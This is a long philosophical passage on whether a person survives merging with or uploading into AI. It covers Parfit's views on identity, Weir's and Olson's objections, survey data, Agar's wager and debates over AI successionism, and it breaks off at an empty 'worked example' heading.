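In his article *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit considered what would happen if two people fused into one. The new person could keep the features of both that are compatible. If one of them loves the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips. Conflicting features that are equally strong may cancel out, so that a loyal Labour voter and a loyal Conservative become one undecided voter. If one feature is stronger, it will remain in a weaker form. Parfit thought that some people would regard fusion as death. He thought this would be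 less absurd than regarding division as death, because the person who results from fusion is not wholly like either of the original two.

The fused person can't be numerically identical to both originals, for the same reason that Dave can't be both of his uploads. Here, though, there are two earlier people and only one later person.

Parfit's two people were roughly equal. Suppose instead that a human with 100 strong features, including tastes, beliefs and plans, merges with an AI that has 9,900. If 70 of the human's features are compatible with the AI's, and the AI's replace the rest, the new being keeps those 70 and is strongly connected to her by Parfit's measure. If only 40 are compatible, the new being is not strongly connected to her. The AI loses little in either case.

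The calculation shows that disagreement with a stronger partner threatens the human, while being a small part of a large system does not. Her psychological connections depend on how many of her own features last, not on how much else the system contains. At least on a psychological theory, a company that wanted its customers to survive a merger would have to build an AI that deferred to the person when the two disagreed.

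But keeping 70 features might not be enough, because all 9,900 of the AI's features could also survive. If the AI was a person, it has a much better claim to be the one who continues. A closest-continuer theorist who also asks which earlier person is closest to the later one would say that the AI survived and gained some human memories. If the AI was not a person and had no mental life, it isn't a rival, and the human can survive with a very large addition. So the human's survival could depend on whether the AI was conscious before the merger, which she may have no way of knowing.

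An animalist would deny that the human and the AI system have fused. The human animal is still alive, with an AI system attached to it, and has not merged with another organism.

### Why a fast system puts pressure on a slow brain

Transhumanist plans rarely stop at adding devices to the brain. Weir notes that their later stages require either uploading or gradually replacing the nervous system. One motive, according to Olson, is that an inorganic person would not be subject to exhaustion, disease or ageing. Another is speed, which would apply even to a brain that never aged.

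Suppose a task takes 100 seconds, of which an AI system works for 90 and the user's brain for 10. If engineers make the AI a thousand times faster, its share falls to 0.09 seconds and the whole task takes 10.09 seconds, 99% of which is the brain's share. However fast the AI becomes, the task will take at least ten seconds as long as the brain does its part. A rival who let the AI do everything would finish in a tenth of a second, about a hundred times faster.

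The user can close most of the gap in speed without surgery. If she lets the AI decide 99 cases out of 100 and thinks through only the remaining one, her average decision time falls to about 0.2 seconds. Each time she does this, she moves some of her decision-making out of her brain. Tetris players already rotate pieces on the screen, without being told to, because it is quicker than rotating them in their heads.

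Schneider told Horgan that people might feel they had to get implants to stay competitive in their jobs or at college. People who already had implants would face the same pressure to add more, and those who relied least on their brains would have the advantage.

None of this makes replacement inevitable. Speed doesn't help someone choose whom to marry, and a law could require a person to make certain decisions, however long that takes. The pressure falls mainly on people who want to match machines and want to achieve this themselves.

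Turner and Schneider advise people to supplement intact brain tissue rather than replace it or hand its work to a device. A patient can easily keep the tissue by refusing to let surgeons remove any, but keeping the work in the brain is much harder. Although the woman who decides one case in a hundred has a complete, healthy brain, it does so little of her work that augmentation has become replacement. On the brain view, she still exists as long as her brain supports a mind, but a growing share of what people credit to her comes from elsewhere.

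### When the biological part dies

If the brain stops working while the artificial part is still running, what remains of the person depends first on what the artificial part was doing. Arbaugh's implant would have no brain signals to read. Otto's notebook would still contain the museum's address, but nobody would think Otto had survived as a notebook, even if it had been part of him. Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may depend only on what is inside the head. If it does, the artificial part could, in a sense, carry on someone's beliefs with nobody left to experience anything.

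A system that had only stored her memories would be like a brain scan, and starting a new mind from its records would raise all the problems of copying. The case for survival is strongest if the system had worked with her brain for years, had done much of her remembering and planning, and was conscious in its own right. Losing her brain might then be like losing one hemisphere, which people can survive.

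Turner and Schneider describe a test, which Schneider calls the chip test, that might help to show whether such a system could be conscious. Surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports some conscious experience with a chip, and researchers ask the patient whether anything is missing. If she says that she can no longer see colour, the chip was the wrong kind to support that experience. The test couldn't confirm that a chip supports experience if the chip perfectly copied the function of the part it replaced, because the patient would give the same answers whether or not the experience was still there.

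Animalism and the psychological theory have opposite implications for whether a person would survive two of the things people most often mean by merging with AI. This is possible because, as Sauchelli points out, a mind or its organism can continue without the other. The table assumes that the artificial part is conscious and that there is no rival candidate for being the original person.

| What happens | Animalism | Brain view | Psychological continuity |
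|---|---|---|---|
| Slow enhancement makes you very different, and your body and brain stay alive | You survive | You survive | You survive, if each stage is strongly connected to the next |
| Sudden enhancement wipes out most of your memories and character, and your body and brain stay alive | You survive | You survive | You cease to exist |
| Your mind moves into a computer, and your body and brain die | You die | You die, if living tissue is necessary | You survive, if the move is the right kind of cause |

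Animalism holds that a person is a human organism, so an animalist can accept an implant that changes her whole psychology but should refuse an upload that preserves all of it. A theorist who ties survival to psychological continuity should refuse that implant and accept the upload.

It is harder to say whether the woman whose brain decided one case in a hundred survives when her brain dies. The system goes on making the other 99 decisions as before, and her colleagues may not notice any change. If those decisions grew out of her own memories and intentions, a psychological theorist can say that most of her mental life had already moved to the system and that she has survived. If they came from aims that the AI brought with it, most of that activity was never hers, and the AI is what continues.

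## Whether identity is what we should care about

If an AI system makes 99% of a woman's decisions and her brain then dies, theories of personal identity differ on whether she survives. On Parfit's view, she doesn't need to know whether she will survive, because once she knows how much of her brain and psychology will continue, and what the cause will be, she knows everything about her future that she has reason to care about. He thought that whether the result would still be *her* is a question about how we use words.

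### The argument from below

Parfit asks what gives people a reason for the special concern they have for their own future, such as dread of a coming pain. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he points out that it would be irrational to prefer severe pain on any other day to mild pain on a future Tuesday, because pain is no worse on a Tuesday. He rejects the common view that people have a much better reason to care about a pain because it will be *theirs* than because it will fall on a Tuesday.

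He starts from a view he calls Reductionism, on which a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Suppose you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and someone tells you that there is therefore a copse on the hill. You have learned a word, but nothing new about the trees. Parfit thinks the same is true of persons. Anyone who knew all about the physical and psychological continuity between you and some later person, and who understood the concept of a person, would have nothing left to discover about whether that person was you. His argument is then short:

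1. Your identity over time is nothing more than other facts, such as the continuity of your brain and psychology.
2. When a fact is nothing more than other facts, any importance it seems to have must belong to them.
3. So personal identity isn't what matters.

He calls this the Argument from Below. Someone who believes in souls can reject its first premise. Parfit accepts that there might have been souls, but he sees no good evidence for them.

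One of Parfit's examples bears directly on gradual replacement. In it, all your brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill you, and surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the new cells, or they could remove the whole brain and then insert all the new cells. If a person lasts as long as their brain does, you survive the hundred operations but not the single one. Yet you end up with the same new cells and the same psychology either way, and only the order of removing and inserting differs. Parfit thinks this order can't matter in itself, so if your ceasing to exist consists only in that difference, it doesn't matter either. He could therefore agree with Weber that slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement doesn't, and still think a patient has no reason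 to prefer the slow one.

The philosopher Mark Johnston replies with an Argument from Above. Even if the lower-level facts don't matter in themselves, they may matter because they add up to your survival, which does. Parfit tests this on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Even if the heartbeat does the patient no good in itself, someone following Johnston's reasoning could still insist that it is good because it makes the patient count as alive, and being alive is good. Parfit thinks this treats language as more important than reality. His example will persuade people who already doubt the value of life without consciousness, but he admits that many others think it would be wrong to let such a patient die.

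Johnston also objects that Parfit's reasoning would prove that nothing matters, since everything may consist in facts about particles, and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit answers that his argument depends on a closer relation between facts. You could work out who survived if you knew the continuities and understood the concept of a person, but you couldn't work out much about anyone from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English. This answer saves the argument, but only for readers who agree that the facts about identity follow from the continuities in this way.

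### How a double success could be a failure

Parfit's other argument doesn't rely on a general rule about which facts matter. Suppose each half of his brain could support his whole mental life. If surgeons destroyed one half and transplanted the other into a body just like his, he would survive, since people survive strokes that disable half the brain. Now suppose they transplant each half into a different body. Like Dave with his two uploads, he can't be either of the people who wake up.

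When two people wake up after two transplants, the original person is not identical to either of them. But Parfit (1993) says in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* that his relation to each of them is "intrinsically the same" as the one that amounted to survival when there was only one transplant. If that relation contained everything that mattered when one person woke up, it still does when two people wake up. Identity therefore isn't what matters, since what matters remains without it.

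Weir applies the case to computer uploads. On the psychological theory with the rule against branching, you survive a single upload but not a double one. Someone who cared about identity would welcome a single upload and dread a double one as much as death. But as Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" If each upload is as good as survival when it is the only one, adding the other can't turn the result into a disaster.

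Parfit offers a comparison to make this easier to accept. In an imaginary community, children are always born as twins, and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage from growing up alone. Everyone there believes it is very important to have a twin. Then some mothers start to have triplets. It would be silly for these parents to grieve that their children have no twins, because the children needed at least one sibling and they have two. Likewise, Parfit thinks you need at least one future person who continues you.

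The version with computers also assumes that what matters can survive without any of the original brain. After the double transplant, each person has half of Parfit's brain, but an upload has none of it. He sums up what matters as there being a living person who is psychologically continuous with him "and/or" has enough of his brain, which leaves open whether an upload would qualify. Someone who thinks the brain is essential to what matters can accept everything he says about the transplants and still see no value in being uploaded.

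### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's argument to challenge the promise that technology will let us live on as machines. He contrasts the intuitive "further-fact" view, on which identity is deep and all-or-nothing, with a revisionary view, on which identity consists only in continuities, which come in degrees. If surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon circuits, it seems that either you or somebody else would experience waking up afterwards. On the revisionary view, there may be no answer as to which. People are like nations on this view. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity we choose to require.

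Transhumanists have to explain both why anyone should want to become a machine person and why anyone could. According to Weir, their explanations conflict:

1. People should want to become machine persons because they will personally escape death and enjoy a far better life.
2. This is a good reason only if your own future existence matters greatly. If Parfit is right, that requires the intuitive view.
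3. People can become machine persons because identity is only a matter of continuity, which uploading or replacement preserves.
4. This requires the revisionary view.
5. The two views are incompatible, so the usual case for becoming a machine person is incoherent.

Weir calls this a "philosophical bait-and-switch". Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) appeals to self-interest by describing a marvellous life that the reader may choose, and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". Elsewhere Bostrom stresses that 150,000 people die every day without access to technology that might have made them posthuman. But the *Transhumanist FAQ* explains how an upload could be you by appealing to a widely accepted position, on which you survive as long as certain information patterns last, such as your memories and values, and your earlier stages help to cause the later ones.

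A transhumanist could keep the intuitive view and argue that the deep fact follows the person into the machine. Weir thinks that Chalmers's hundred small steps don't support this, for the same reasons he gives with his Lego example. Others hope that a superintelligent AI will work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir answers that more computing power wouldn't help because, on the intuitive view, facts about identity don't follow from physical and psychological facts. The AI would need new evidence about where souls go. Engineers can't rely on God to take care of this, as believers in resurrection can. Weir concludes that someone who holds the intuitive view should accept only moderate enhancements, to avoid being accidentally replaced.

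### Cubes, amethysts and a destroyed computer

The other way to escape the dilemma is to accept that identity is only continuity and insist that it still matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defends this view by imagining someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for square faces or six-sidedness. When she learns that a cube just is a six-sided solid with square faces, Sosa argues, she should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. By the same reasoning, we should value continuity without branching if that is what identity turns out to be.

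Weir replies with the example of someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness. If they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz, they can reasonably value it less. Weir thinks Parfit's readers are in the same position, because they have learned that identity isn't the deep fact they took it for.

Which story fits depends on why people value their future. The amethyst owner wanted the stone only because of a false belief, whereas the cube lover had no false belief about cubes. Parfit gives evidence that many of us believe in a deep fact, since we feel that even the fullest description of a puzzling case leaves something out. But this doesn't show that our concern for our future depends on that belief. A child who dreads tomorrow's visit to the dentist probably has no view about whether there is a deep fact. Sosa's reply is therefore stronger than Weir allows,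 at least for a reader who hasn't yet sided with Parfit. It still has a serious drawback, because Sosa holds that we should value continuity *without branching* even in the double upload, which makes a second copy as bad as death.

Johnston avoids that problem. He thinks identity ordinarily matters, but that if you were going to branch, it would be reasonable to extend your concern for yourself to both resulting people. He calls this a sensible response to "a bizarre case" and sees no reason to draw conclusions from it about ordinary life. Weir answers that transhumanists plan to make bizarre cases common. Kurzweil, for example, hopes that people will back themselves up. A transhumanist who followed Johnston would have to tell customers that making several copies would end their existence and that they shouldn't regard this as a significant drawback. That advice is hard to reconcile with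 calling death a tragedy. The objection is good against a future in which backups are common, but weaker against someone who wants a single upload, since Johnston could say that identity matters there as usual.

Lewis's theory seems to remove the conflict. If Dave's two uploads, East and West, were two people who shared their temporal parts until the scan, then both survive it, and caring about survival would be the same as caring about continuity.

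Parfit showed that wanting to survive is different from wanting psychological continuity. Suppose Dave's mind is scanned and run on two computers, East and West, and somebody then destroys West. On Lewis's account, the person who consists of Dave's early life and West's short one is now dead. But East is still running, and he is psychologically continuous with everything that this person was before the scan. The dead man therefore got what he wanted if he wanted only continuity, but not if he wanted to survive himself. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person can rationally want only that *someone* will be continuous with them. Weir adds that Lewis also needs a cutoff for how much continuity makes one person, which Lewis admitted was more or less arbitrary. It is hard to see how anything important could depend on where we put it.

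### What is left for a reader who accepts Parfit

Someone who accepts Parfit's view should agree with Weir about all three escapes. Parfit himself gave the reply to Lewis, and the amethyst story makes much the same point as the Argument from Below. But someone who accepts Parfit's view need not accept Weir's conclusion that Parfit's arguments appear to be "fatal" to transhumanism.

Weir considers the fallback that people might upload themselves for the sake of the continuities alone. Bostrom hinted at this when he wrote that preserving personal identity "is not everything" and that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves flourished. Weir has little interest in future people who have his memories but aren't him in any deeper sense, and he would rather live on through his children and philosophy articles.

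On Parfit's view, nobody stays the same person over time in any sense deeper than physical and psychological continuity. The person who wakes up in your bed tomorrow will have your memories and plans and most of your brain, but no further fact makes that person you. Someone who accepts this and still saves for retirement can't dismiss an upload merely because such a fact is missing. They would need a different objection, such as that the upload lacks their brain or might not be conscious.

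Weir is right that much of the advertising would have to be dropped. Parfit thinks that the continuities matter less than people suppose identity to matter, so on his view both uploading and ordinary survival are less of a benefit. He describes his own death as the fact that no later experiences will be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and says that in this description it "seems to disappear". Someone who finds that consoling can't also call death the greatest of evils, but they could still think it worth preventing, just as they could think a disease worth treating.

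Weir also argues that people who value the continuities should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible. This follows only if the options are otherwise equally good. Suppose someone cares about each future year in proportion to the share of her present connections that remains in it. To use invented figures, thirty ordinary years with an average share of 60% would count as 18 full years, while five hundred years of radical enhancement with an average share of 5% would count as 25. She would have a reason to choose the radical option even though it would leave her almost unconnected to her present self. Parfit gives no such formula, and a person whose concern fell faster than her connections did would choose differently.

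### Olson's kidnappers

People who want to upload themselves may not care whether Parfit is right about identity in general. Olson expects them to fall back on the claim that an upload would be just as good for you even if it wouldn't be you, and he tests this claim with two unpleasant cases.

In one of Olson's thought experiments, kidnappers plan to scan his brain without harming it and create an upload. They will then torture either the upload or the man with his body, and he must choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, Olson should have no preference. But he would much rather they tortured the upload, even if he were completely selfish. He suspects that a selfish Olson wouldn't care about the upload at all.

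In the other, criminals have learned to scan people from a distance while they sleep and are torturing the resulting uploads. Olson hears that they have been active in his neighbourhood. He would find this much less frightening than a similar chance that criminals would torture the person who wakes up in his bed.

Parfit assumes that whether your relation to a later person contains what matters can't depend on whether a third person exists. His arguments therefore rule out the view that an upload has what matters only if the original body is gone. Olson says that no philosopher he knows of has held this view.

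Parfit and Olson therefore share a principle but reason from it in opposite directions. Parfit starts with a single success, judges it as good as survival, and concludes that a double success is too. Olson starts with an upload whose original is still alive, judges it to be little more than a stranger, and concludes that an upload whose original is dead is no better. Parfit's starting point is secure for brain halves, because people do live with half a brain, but Olson disputes it for uploads.

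Olson's starting point is also open to doubt. His preference for sparing the man with his body shows only that this man has more of what matters, perhaps because he has the brain as well as the psychology. To conclude that the upload has none of it, Olson has to rely on his suspicion that he wouldn't care about the upload at all. Parfit would also question what these feelings prove. He says that if a Replica were going to take over his life, he would not look forward to that life, but he thinks this kind of concern may have no ground. Olson admits that he isn't very confident and may be wrong about what would be in his interest.

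### Persons, species and successors

Parfit separates several kinds of concern about the future. We want our hopes and ambitions to succeed. We care about our future selves partly as we care about relatives and friends. Most of us also have an egoistic concern, which lets us fearfully anticipate our own pain but not a child's, however much we love the child. Other people can fulfil our hopes and receive our care after we die. But merging with AI can satisfy our egoistic concern only if we survive the merger, or if someone afterwards at least has the relation to us that Parfit thinks matters.

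Promoters of merging with AI often leave it unclear whether they are concerned with the individual or the species. Schneider told Horgan that transhumanists want greater intelligence and longer lives for the sake of both. But a species can outlast its members, and if a psychological theory of personal identity is true, every person could survive by moving into a computer while *Homo sapiens* died out.

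| What happens | People now alive | The human species | Who comes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have children and die, as now | Die | Survives | Human descendants |
| People add devices gradually and keep living bodies | Survive until their bodies die, on most theories | Survives, unless they change too much to count as human | Enhanced humans |
| Everyone uploads, and a psychological theory that allows it is true | Survive | Dies out | The same people, in computers |
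| Everyone uploads, and animalism is true | Die | Dies out | Copies of them |
| AI systems that people built from scratch take over, and humans disappear | Die | Dies out | AI systems that learned from humans |

The two rows about uploading describe the same physical events. Parfit would say they differ only in how they describe those events. "Does humanity survive?" may be an empty question in the same way, because the boundary of humanity is as vague as that of a nation.

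On the no-self view, nobody in the table survives, because there was never a self to survive. Schneider notes in her Nautilus article that people who hold this view can still wish for a superintelligent "successor". But a successor that didn't start from anyone's brain could satisfy that wish just as well, so the wish is no reason to merge with AI instead of simply building it.

### Musk's bootloader

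A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no more work to do. In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* (2026). In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly looked as though they were.

On October 5, 2026, Musk sounded more cheerful, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety. The AI critic Gary Marcus read the post as showing that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't go that far, since a computer may keep its bootloader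 after it has started, but its description of success doesn't mention any living humans. Musk founded Neuralink to keep people from being left behind, yet this standard of success could be met even if everyone were left behind.

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks such remarks belong to a wider pattern. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two groups, one that wants AI systems built from scratch to displace us and another that wants posthumans to be "transformed versions" of ourselves. Torres puts Altman in the second group because Altman wants humans to merge with machines and has signed up with Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. Torres counts both groups as favouring human extinction. Some people in these groups say they want ordinary humans to live alongside their successors, but Torres finds this implausible, because humans would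 be useless to posthumans and would use up resources.

That prediction depends on who the posthumans are. If they were uploaded people, many would have parents or children who still had bodies, and they might want to protect them. But Torres (2025) argued in an earlier article, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, that uploading might copy your mind but wouldn't upload *you*, because selves can't be copied. If so, merging through uploading also ends in replacement, and the two groups differ mainly in how closely the replacements resemble us. The investor Peter Thiel, who wants technology to transform people radically, has a similar worry and told an interviewer that he would rather keep his body than have "just a computer program that simulates me".

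Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, also objects that nobody asked the rest of the world, and claims that practically none of the planet's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. Torres cites no survey for this, and some people plainly do want it. But the objection needs only the weaker claim that a small group is making an irreversible choice for everybody else. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes the related charge that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

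The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella argues that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, as Shapiro (2026) explains in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Shapiro disagrees with him but finds the case for successors compelling. He writes that unless humans have souls, there is no scientific reason why they must always be superior to machines. That may be true, but people would still have an interest in staying alive if something superior to them existed.

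Ginevra Davis gives a gentler reply in Arena Magazine. She thinks being a bootloader "is not necessarily bad", because people do the same for one another, and she gives the example of the immigrants who came to Ellis Island. Many parents make sacrifices for a future their children will enjoy more than they will, and they don't think their lives wasted. Parfit would recognise this as concern for other people and for the success of one's own hopes.

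But the immigrants chose to make the journey, and their children didn't need them to disappear. A superintelligence that learned from the writings of billions of people would also not be strongly connected to any of them. Even on Parfit's generous account, it would not preserve what matters for any individual, though an upload might.

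## How to decide when the theories disagree

Someone who accepts Parfit's view can decide whether to upload without first settling who survives. Everyone else may one day have to decide whether to consent while the theories still imply opposite answers. People who can't settle a question themselves often ask those who have studied it.

### What philosophers believe

In late 2020, 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed the second PhilPapers survey. They could accept a view or lean towards it, endorse more than one, or give some other answer. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists the questions and answers.

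| Question as worded | Answers that respondents accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| "Personal identity: biological view, psychological view, or further-fact view?" | Psychological 43.7%, biological 19.1%, further-fact 14.9%, other 26.6% |
| "Teletransporter (new matter)" | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 24.8% |
| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.4% |

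About 1,000 people answered the uploading question, which was one of 60 extra questions. Each person had to answer ten of these and could choose to answer more, so people interested in uploading may be overrepresented.

The apparent reversal in philosophers' opinion on teletransportation may partly reflect changes in the survey. In the first survey, more philosophers chose survival than death. *Who Are You?* (Carroll 2009) puts support for survival at 36%, while Chalmers cites 38%. More chose death in the 2020 survey, but it covered many more departments and counted skipped questions differently. When the organisers compared similar departments, teletransportation was not among the ten largest shifts of opinion.

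Judgments about whether a person would survive a procedure also closely follow theories of identity. In 2009, most people who held a psychological theory said that a person survives teletransportation, while most who held a biological theory said that the person dies. A poll about a procedure therefore largely measures which theory the respondents hold, so it offers little extra help to someone who can't choose between the theories.

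Respondents doubted survival more for uploading than for teletransportation, probably because they could also doubt whether an upload would be conscious. A traveller teletransported to Mars would still have a living brain. In the same survey, 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected the idea.

Among surveyed philosophers who took a side, about twice as many called uploading death as called it survival. This is a weak reason for caution. The survey's organisers don't present their results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views converge on it.

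### What practitioners and the public believe

People who work on preserving the dead for possible revival are much more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues invited 46 of them to take a survey, and 22 replied. The researchers asked what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming engineers did it as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would revive them, with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not revive them.

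That makes 73% in favour, but each person counts for more than four percentage points, and few people would enter this field if they thought revival was impossible. Michael Cerullo, who defends branching identity, co-wrote the survey.

Psychologists and philosophers have also tested whether ordinary people's judgements are consistent. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described two stories that seem to call for opposite answers. In one, a person's psychology moves to a new body, and readers tend to think the person moves too. In the other, doctors are going to wipe your mind and then hurt your body, and you still dread the pain, as if you would be there to feel it. If both reactions are typical, intuitions about such cases contradict each other and are a poor guide to whether a person survives.

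*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports a test of this with US residents recruited online. In the first experiment, 733 people each read one of eight versions of the stories. Some answered the question "Do you survive the procedure?" and others said whether they would feel the pain of injections given afterwards. Most people said yes to every version, even when the operation failed and none of the patient's memories, beliefs or character remained. A second experiment, with 1,109 people, included versions in which no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after, and most people still said yes.

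These answers are consistent, so they don't support Williams's worry. The researchers suggest that people may have a very undemanding idea of survival, perhaps that of a soul with no features of its own. A simpler explanation is that people took "survive the procedure" in its ordinary sense of leaving the operating theatre alive. Another is that the transplant story moves the patient's own brain, so a defender of the brain view would say yes whether or not the memories lasted. The researchers also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and none of the stories involved a computer.

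Most studies of public attitudes to uploading have focused on questions other than identity. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed 128 people clips from a television drama and a video game about uploaded characters. Of these participants, 38% were willing to upload if their physical body were dying, but only 28% would accept existing as a copy. Most were noticeably concerned that the upload would not truly be them. The study had no comparison group, so the clips' effect on the answers is unknown.

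In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues asked 1,007 people to morally judge a scientist in a story. Tiny robots replace the scientist's neurons one by one, then copy his brain's functions to a computer. Participants rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers. In the story, the scientist wakes up inside the computer, which presupposes that he survives the transfer, a claim that philosophers dispute.

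### Whether agreement could settle the matter

*Conventionalism* about personal identity is the view that shared opinion helps determine whether a person survives. If it is true, opinion polls are far more important than they would otherwise be. On this view, facts about brains and memories don't depend on what anyone thinks, but whether they make someone the same person over time depends partly on our practices, such as whom we hold to old promises and whose future we save for. In a society where people plan for their uploads' futures and greet uploads as old friends, people might survive a procedure that would end their lives in a society that held funerals for them.

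In *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, Bamford and Danaher (2017) distinguish two questions about Jack, a man whose personality is transferred to a synthetic human. Jack wants to know whether he will continue as a subject of experience, while everyone else has to decide whether to give the synthetic Jack the original's rights, debts and friendships. Bamford and Danaher argue that personal identity is largely a social construct from both perspectives, so to count as the same person, an upload needs a network of relationships and other people who believe it is that person.

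The main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognise a child as the return of the previous Dalai Lama, and the child takes over his name, office and obligations. The two authors disagree about how far the idea extends. One holds that there are only beliefs about who is who, with no objective truth behind them. The other thinks this may miss something, because a hermit who has lived in complete isolation since birth would surely have some identity, if an impoverished one.

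One objection to conventionalism is that a practice can be mistaken. Suppose a court declares a missing sailor dead. His wife can remarry and his children can inherit, but if he is alive on an island, the court was wrong. A conventionalist can reply that the court was wrong by our own standards, since our practice counts a living man with that body as the sailor. But we might have no such standard for uploading.

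A second case is harder for conventionalists to answer. Suppose a society treats every upload as the original person and assumes that scanning always destroys the brain. One day a scanner fails to destroy a patient's brain, and he wakes up. His family are already celebrating with the upload, who is legally him. Showing him the law would not persuade him that he had ceased to exist. A conventionalist could reply that the practice developed without this case in mind, but would then be conceding that something other than current practice should guide its revision.

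The first customers to ask whether uploading is survival can't rely on custom either, because none exists yet. Telling a customer that everyone will agree to call it survival doesn't answer her if she wants to know whether she will wake up. Social acceptance matters a great deal for Jack's house, marriage and bank account, but it would settle whether he survives only if conventionalism were true, which is itself in dispute.

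### Why the upload's word is no evidence

Testimony from the first successful upload would not settle the question, because a faithful copy would say "it worked" whether or not the original person survived.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 40% chance that a faithful, conscious upload would be her. If she is right, she will wake up in the computer and report success. If she is wrong, somebody new will wake up with all her memories, including the memory of hoping to wake up there, and will report success just as sincerely. Say the chance of the report is 99% in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

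0.4 × 0.99 ÷ (0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.99) = 0.4

Her 40% hasn't moved, and a thousand more reports wouldn't move it.

The upload's report is evidence that the copy is faithful, because a badly damaged copy would be less likely to sound like her. If she had thought a faithful copy was 80% likely, and a faithful copy would always pass for her but an unfaithful one only 30% of the time, a convincing conversation should raise the 80% to about 93%. So her friends can learn from talking to the upload that the engineers copied her well, but not that she is the one talking.

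An upload's opinion about whether the original person survived isn't evidence either way, because the upload would have inherited that person's beliefs about identity. One of the practitioners who answered McKenzie and colleagues remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on. Similarly, an uploaded animalist might insist that the real person was dead.

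Enthusiasts would volunteer first, so nearly all the early uploads would say that they had survived. Kurzweil expects uploads to be clever and charming enough to convince everyone that they are conscious, and to get angry with anyone who doubts it. In reply, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) compares their persuasiveness to that of a subprime lender who assures house buyers that they can afford the mortgage. The uploads might well win over the public without adding to the philosophical evidence.

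### Agar's wager

If nobody can find out whether uploading works, deciding whether to upload is a bet. Agar's argument against uploading assumes that the process destroys the brain. He calls the argument "Searle's Wager", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. Agar modelled it on Pascal's argument that even a doubter should bet on God.

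| | Computers can think | Computers can't think |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| You upload | You live, with much greater enhancements | You die, and a machine without a mind replaces you |

Agar supposes that you are 80% sure computers can think. You could confidently argue for that view at a conference, but he contends that the remaining 20% doubt makes uploading irrational. One reason is that you would have a lot to lose, because uploading would require a complete understanding of the brain, and medicine will probably have extended healthy life long before we reach it.

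Agar's second reason is that the extra benefits are worth less than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both have an expected return of $100,000. Likewise, a modestly enhanced person could already live long, stay healthy and learn languages easily, and would have few desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. Agar also fears that someone with such an intellect might stop caring about her children.

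He makes an exception for people who are dying of an incurable disease when uploading becomes available, since they have little to lose.

The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide anyone, because too many actions, such as crossing the road, carry that risk. He also thought the risk was probably lower than Agar supposed. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Levy added that a person who already had every biological enhancement might value further enhancements much more than we do.

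Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is still too high. He said that when well-informed people disagree with you for honest reasons, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagined an all-knowing being who offers you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and kills you if they are false. Agar was fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form. The imagined bet is also less favourable than the real choice, because its prize is trivial. Danaher noted in his first IEET article on the debate that Agar's case depends on the loss being much greater than the gain.

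On Agar's own figures, if a biological future is worth 1 and death is worth 0, uploading with an 80% chance of success is worth the risk whenever the uploaded future is worth more than 1.25. So a 20% risk of death is not enough to reject uploading. Agar must also claim that an uploaded life would be less than a quarter better than a long, healthy, enhanced biological one. That is possible, but people who dream of exploring the galaxy for a million years would deny it.

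However, Agar's table leaves out the danger that the upload would be conscious but be somebody else. Someone who is 80% sure that uploads would be conscious, and 40% sure that a conscious upload would be her, should put her chance of surviving at only 32%. The uploaded life would then have to be worth more than three times as much as the biological one to justify the risk. The wager is stronger as an argument about identity than about machine consciousness.

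### A worked example

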